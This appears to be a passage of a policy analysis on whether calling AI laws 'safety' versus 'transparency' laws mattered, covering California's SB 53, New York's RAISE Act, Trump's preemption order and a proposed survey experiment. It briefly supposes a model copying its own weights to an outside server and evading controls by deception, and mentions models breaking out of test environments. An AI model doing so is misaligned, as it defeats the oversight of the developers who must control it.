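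Newsom is unlikely to have thought "safety" was a liability, since he used the word freely when he signed SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes him calling the act "frontier AI safety legislation". It also describes California as a leader in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the phrase from the title of Biden's revoked order. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), addressed to the state senate, he regretted the lack of "national AI safety standards".

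### New York kept "Safety" in the name

The first version of the RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it under a New York procedure in which a governor signs a bill after legislators agree to amend it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025) and the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

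The two states now have laws that match for pages at a time, one named for transparency and the other for safety, and governors signed both. This is the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison, and the title made no visible difference to adoption. New York's bill also kept the same name while the governor's attitude toward it changed with its content.

Because both governors were Democrats, the comparison cannot show how a Republican would have reacted to "Safety" in the name. It is also limited because another large state had already adopted most of the final text, which gave Hochul a reason to accept it that Newsom did not have in 2024. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because companies would face fewer conflicting rules.

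Accounts of the bargaining give no sign that the word "safety" played a part in it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe Hochul pushing the penalties down while legislators kept the 72-hour deadline. They quote her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Private conversations may have gone differently, but legislators used the word publicly. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also calls SB 53 an "AI safety bill".

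Negotiators did bargain over less prominent words. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the risk. The difference could matter in court, because New York's attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. A prosecutor could more easily check a company's conduct against a framework that describes who can copy a model and who must approve each copy than against one that says only that the company takes the theft of models seriously.

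Both signed laws replaced the "safety and security protocol" of the earlier texts with a "frontier AI framework", which may be a sign of avoiding the word "safety". But companies already used several names for this kind of document. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) lists "preparedness frameworks", "safety frameworks" and "safety and security frameworks", and treats them as examples of the same policy. The more important change was in the standard. New York's protocol had to describe measures that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, while the framework only has to explain what the company does.

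### What counts as a safety incident

The term "safety incident" also kept the word "safety", but its meaning narrowed. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server. Engineers find the copy two days later and delete it, and nobody is hurt.

Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the escape if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, unauthorized copying of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer would also have to report the escape if the model had used deception to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the server had just been left open, the developer probably would not have to report the escape.

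Legislators kept the word "safety" but narrowed what it required. A reader who compared only titles would conclude that New York had not narrowed its requirements, and one who counted uses of "safety" in the text would also miss most of the change.

The word matters legally in one provision of New York's final text, which lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements to the extent that it decides they would "facilitate safety and transparency". The act doesn't define "safety", so a company could argue that a requirement about biased answers, for example, falls outside it. The company could cite the act's concern with catastrophic risk, while the office could rely on the word's broader meanings. California's act gives its agencies no comparable power, so this dispute could not arise there in the same way.

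### "Child safety" in the order on state laws

The order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, contains a clearer example of a phrase with consequences. The order aims to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by passing a federal law, but a president cannot do so just by issuing an order, so Trump told two advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

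The order, as published in the Federal Register, lists kinds of state law that the proposal must not preempt. The first is "child safety protections", though the order does not define "child safety". The others are rules on data centers (except general permitting reforms), rules on a state government's own use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

The exemption is also narrower than it first appears, because it applies only to the proposal. Other parts of the order gave officials more immediate ways to put pressure on states:

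- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list could lose some federal money for broadband, and agencies were to consider similar conditions for other grants.

None of these provisions exempts child safety, so a state with a law on children's chatbots could face a lawsuit even though the president had promised not to ask Congress to override that law.

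The phrase "child safety" covers only some of the laws that could be called safety laws. It clearly covers a ban on chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. It does not cover the RAISE Act, which has "Safety" in its name but concerns catastrophes, not children in particular. New York's later law on "unsafe" companion features is harder to classify because it also affects adults whose age a company has not checked, and an opponent could say that this goes beyond child safety.

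Having "transparency" in its title did not protect an act from the order. The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, so an act consisting largely of disclosure duties was an obvious candidate. The only state law the order describes is Colorado's, which it attacks for banning "algorithmic discrimination". The drafters objected to a kind of duty, so a different title would not have spared Colorado's law.

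Some of Trump's allies separated acceptable AI rules from unacceptable ones differently than the order did. The America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* treats child safety and transparency as protections worth keeping and contrasts them with "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Much of SB 53 might survive under that distinction, but its prospects were worse under the order's wording.

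### The exemption in 2026

The White House changed the exemption when it published its proposals in March 2026. The text that AGORA reproduces no longer uses the phrase "child safety". It would let states enforce "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material.

A generally applicable law covers conduct whatever technology a person uses. For example, a ban on possessing sexual images of children applies whether a camera or an AI model produced them. A law that requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal messages is written for AI, so it might fail this test even though it plainly qualifies as a child safety protection. However, the proposals are not quite consistent, because another passage would preserve states' general powers, "including particular laws to protect children", and a state could argue that its chatbot law is one of those.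 Lawyers would now be arguing over the meaning of "generally applicable" instead of "safety".

The White House also proposed that states should not regulate AI development at all. That rule would threaten both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whatever their titles.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

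The following week brought the nearest thing to a trade over safety. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for three measures:

- the Kids Online Safety Act;
- the NO FAKES Act, on unauthorized digital copies of people;
- federal rules on checking users' ages.

Child safety was valuable enough to bargain with, but the negotiators were offering bills that imposed duties, and free speech groups objected to what those bills would do. A better example of bargaining with the word itself would be a deal in which one side accepted a new title and left the duties unchanged.

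ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president's warning. Many of the year's new laws protected children, which the exemption may have encouraged. But this is weak evidence of the exemption's influence, because California had passed a law on companion chatbots two months before the order.

By September, some senators wanted stricter rules than either governor had accepted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. California and New York had both dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The idea returned in Washington after a summer in which models broke out of their test environments. The word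 "unsafe" was no more fashionable there than it had been in Sacramento, so new capabilities explain the idea's return better than any change in vocabulary.

### What survived the end of Biden's order

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 provides another test of whether the wording mattered. If the objection was mainly to the word "safe", we would expect similar duties to have returned under other names.

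AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* marks Biden's order as defunct. The order's instruction to make companies report on their largest models ended with it. But revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Trump's replacement order directed officials to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office's memo on agencies' own use of AI lasted until April 2025, and its replacement had much the same scope. NIST's framework was older than Biden's order and did not depend on it.

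Several of the duties on companies have later counterparts:

| Duty in Biden's order | Later counterpart | Main label | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the results of adversarial tests | SB 53 and the RAISE Act require published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Transparency in California, safety in New York | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
| Report how the company protects a model's weights | Both state laws require the published framework to cover this | The same | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
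| Tell the government about a powerful model early | Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access before other partners | Security | No |
| Report large computing clusters | Neither state law requires this | None | No |

The threshold of 10^26 operations also remained in use after the order was revoked. It appears in SB 53, which Newsom signed eight months later, and in both versions of the RAISE Act.

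Similar duties returned under the names "transparency" and "security", but their substance had changed too. Biden's order required companies to report to the Commerce Department, whereas California and New York require them to publish much of the information, so "transparency" is an accurate name. "Security" is also accurate for Trump's voluntary order of June 2026, which concerns models' cyber capabilities. If the word "safe" had been the only obstacle, the administration could have kept the compulsory reports and called them security reports.

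The state laws were not purely a reaction to Trump. SB 1047 used the 10^26 threshold while Biden was president, and SB 53 built on the debate over that bill. Legislators also noted in SB 53's findings that leading companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

### Testing the label by experiment

Real bills always differ in more than their titles, so a survey experiment would better isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers could show everyone the same summary of SB 53 but call it the "AI Safety Act", the "AI Security Act" or the "AI Transparency Act". With the titles assigned at random, any large difference in support would come from the label. None of the studies discussed so far included such an experiment, though others may have.

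A better experiment would vary the bill's duties as well as its title. Half of the people shown each title would read about a requirement to publish frameworks, and the other half about a ban on risky releases. Researchers could then compare the effect of changing the title with the effect of changing the duties. If "Safety" in the title lowered support by 3 points and the ban lowered it by 20, a sponsor would do better to negotiate over the ban.

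To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 percent support, the survey would need about 1,560 people for each title, or nearly 4,700 for all three. Cruz's remarks suggest that any effect would be strongest among Republicans, and testing that would require about 4,700 more people, all of them Republicans.

Public opinion can only partly explain whether the wording mattered, because neither Newsom nor Hochul put these bills to a popular vote. Surveying legislators would be more informative, but California has only 120. Even if all of them answered, each of the three titles would be shown to just 40 legislators, and researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 31 points.
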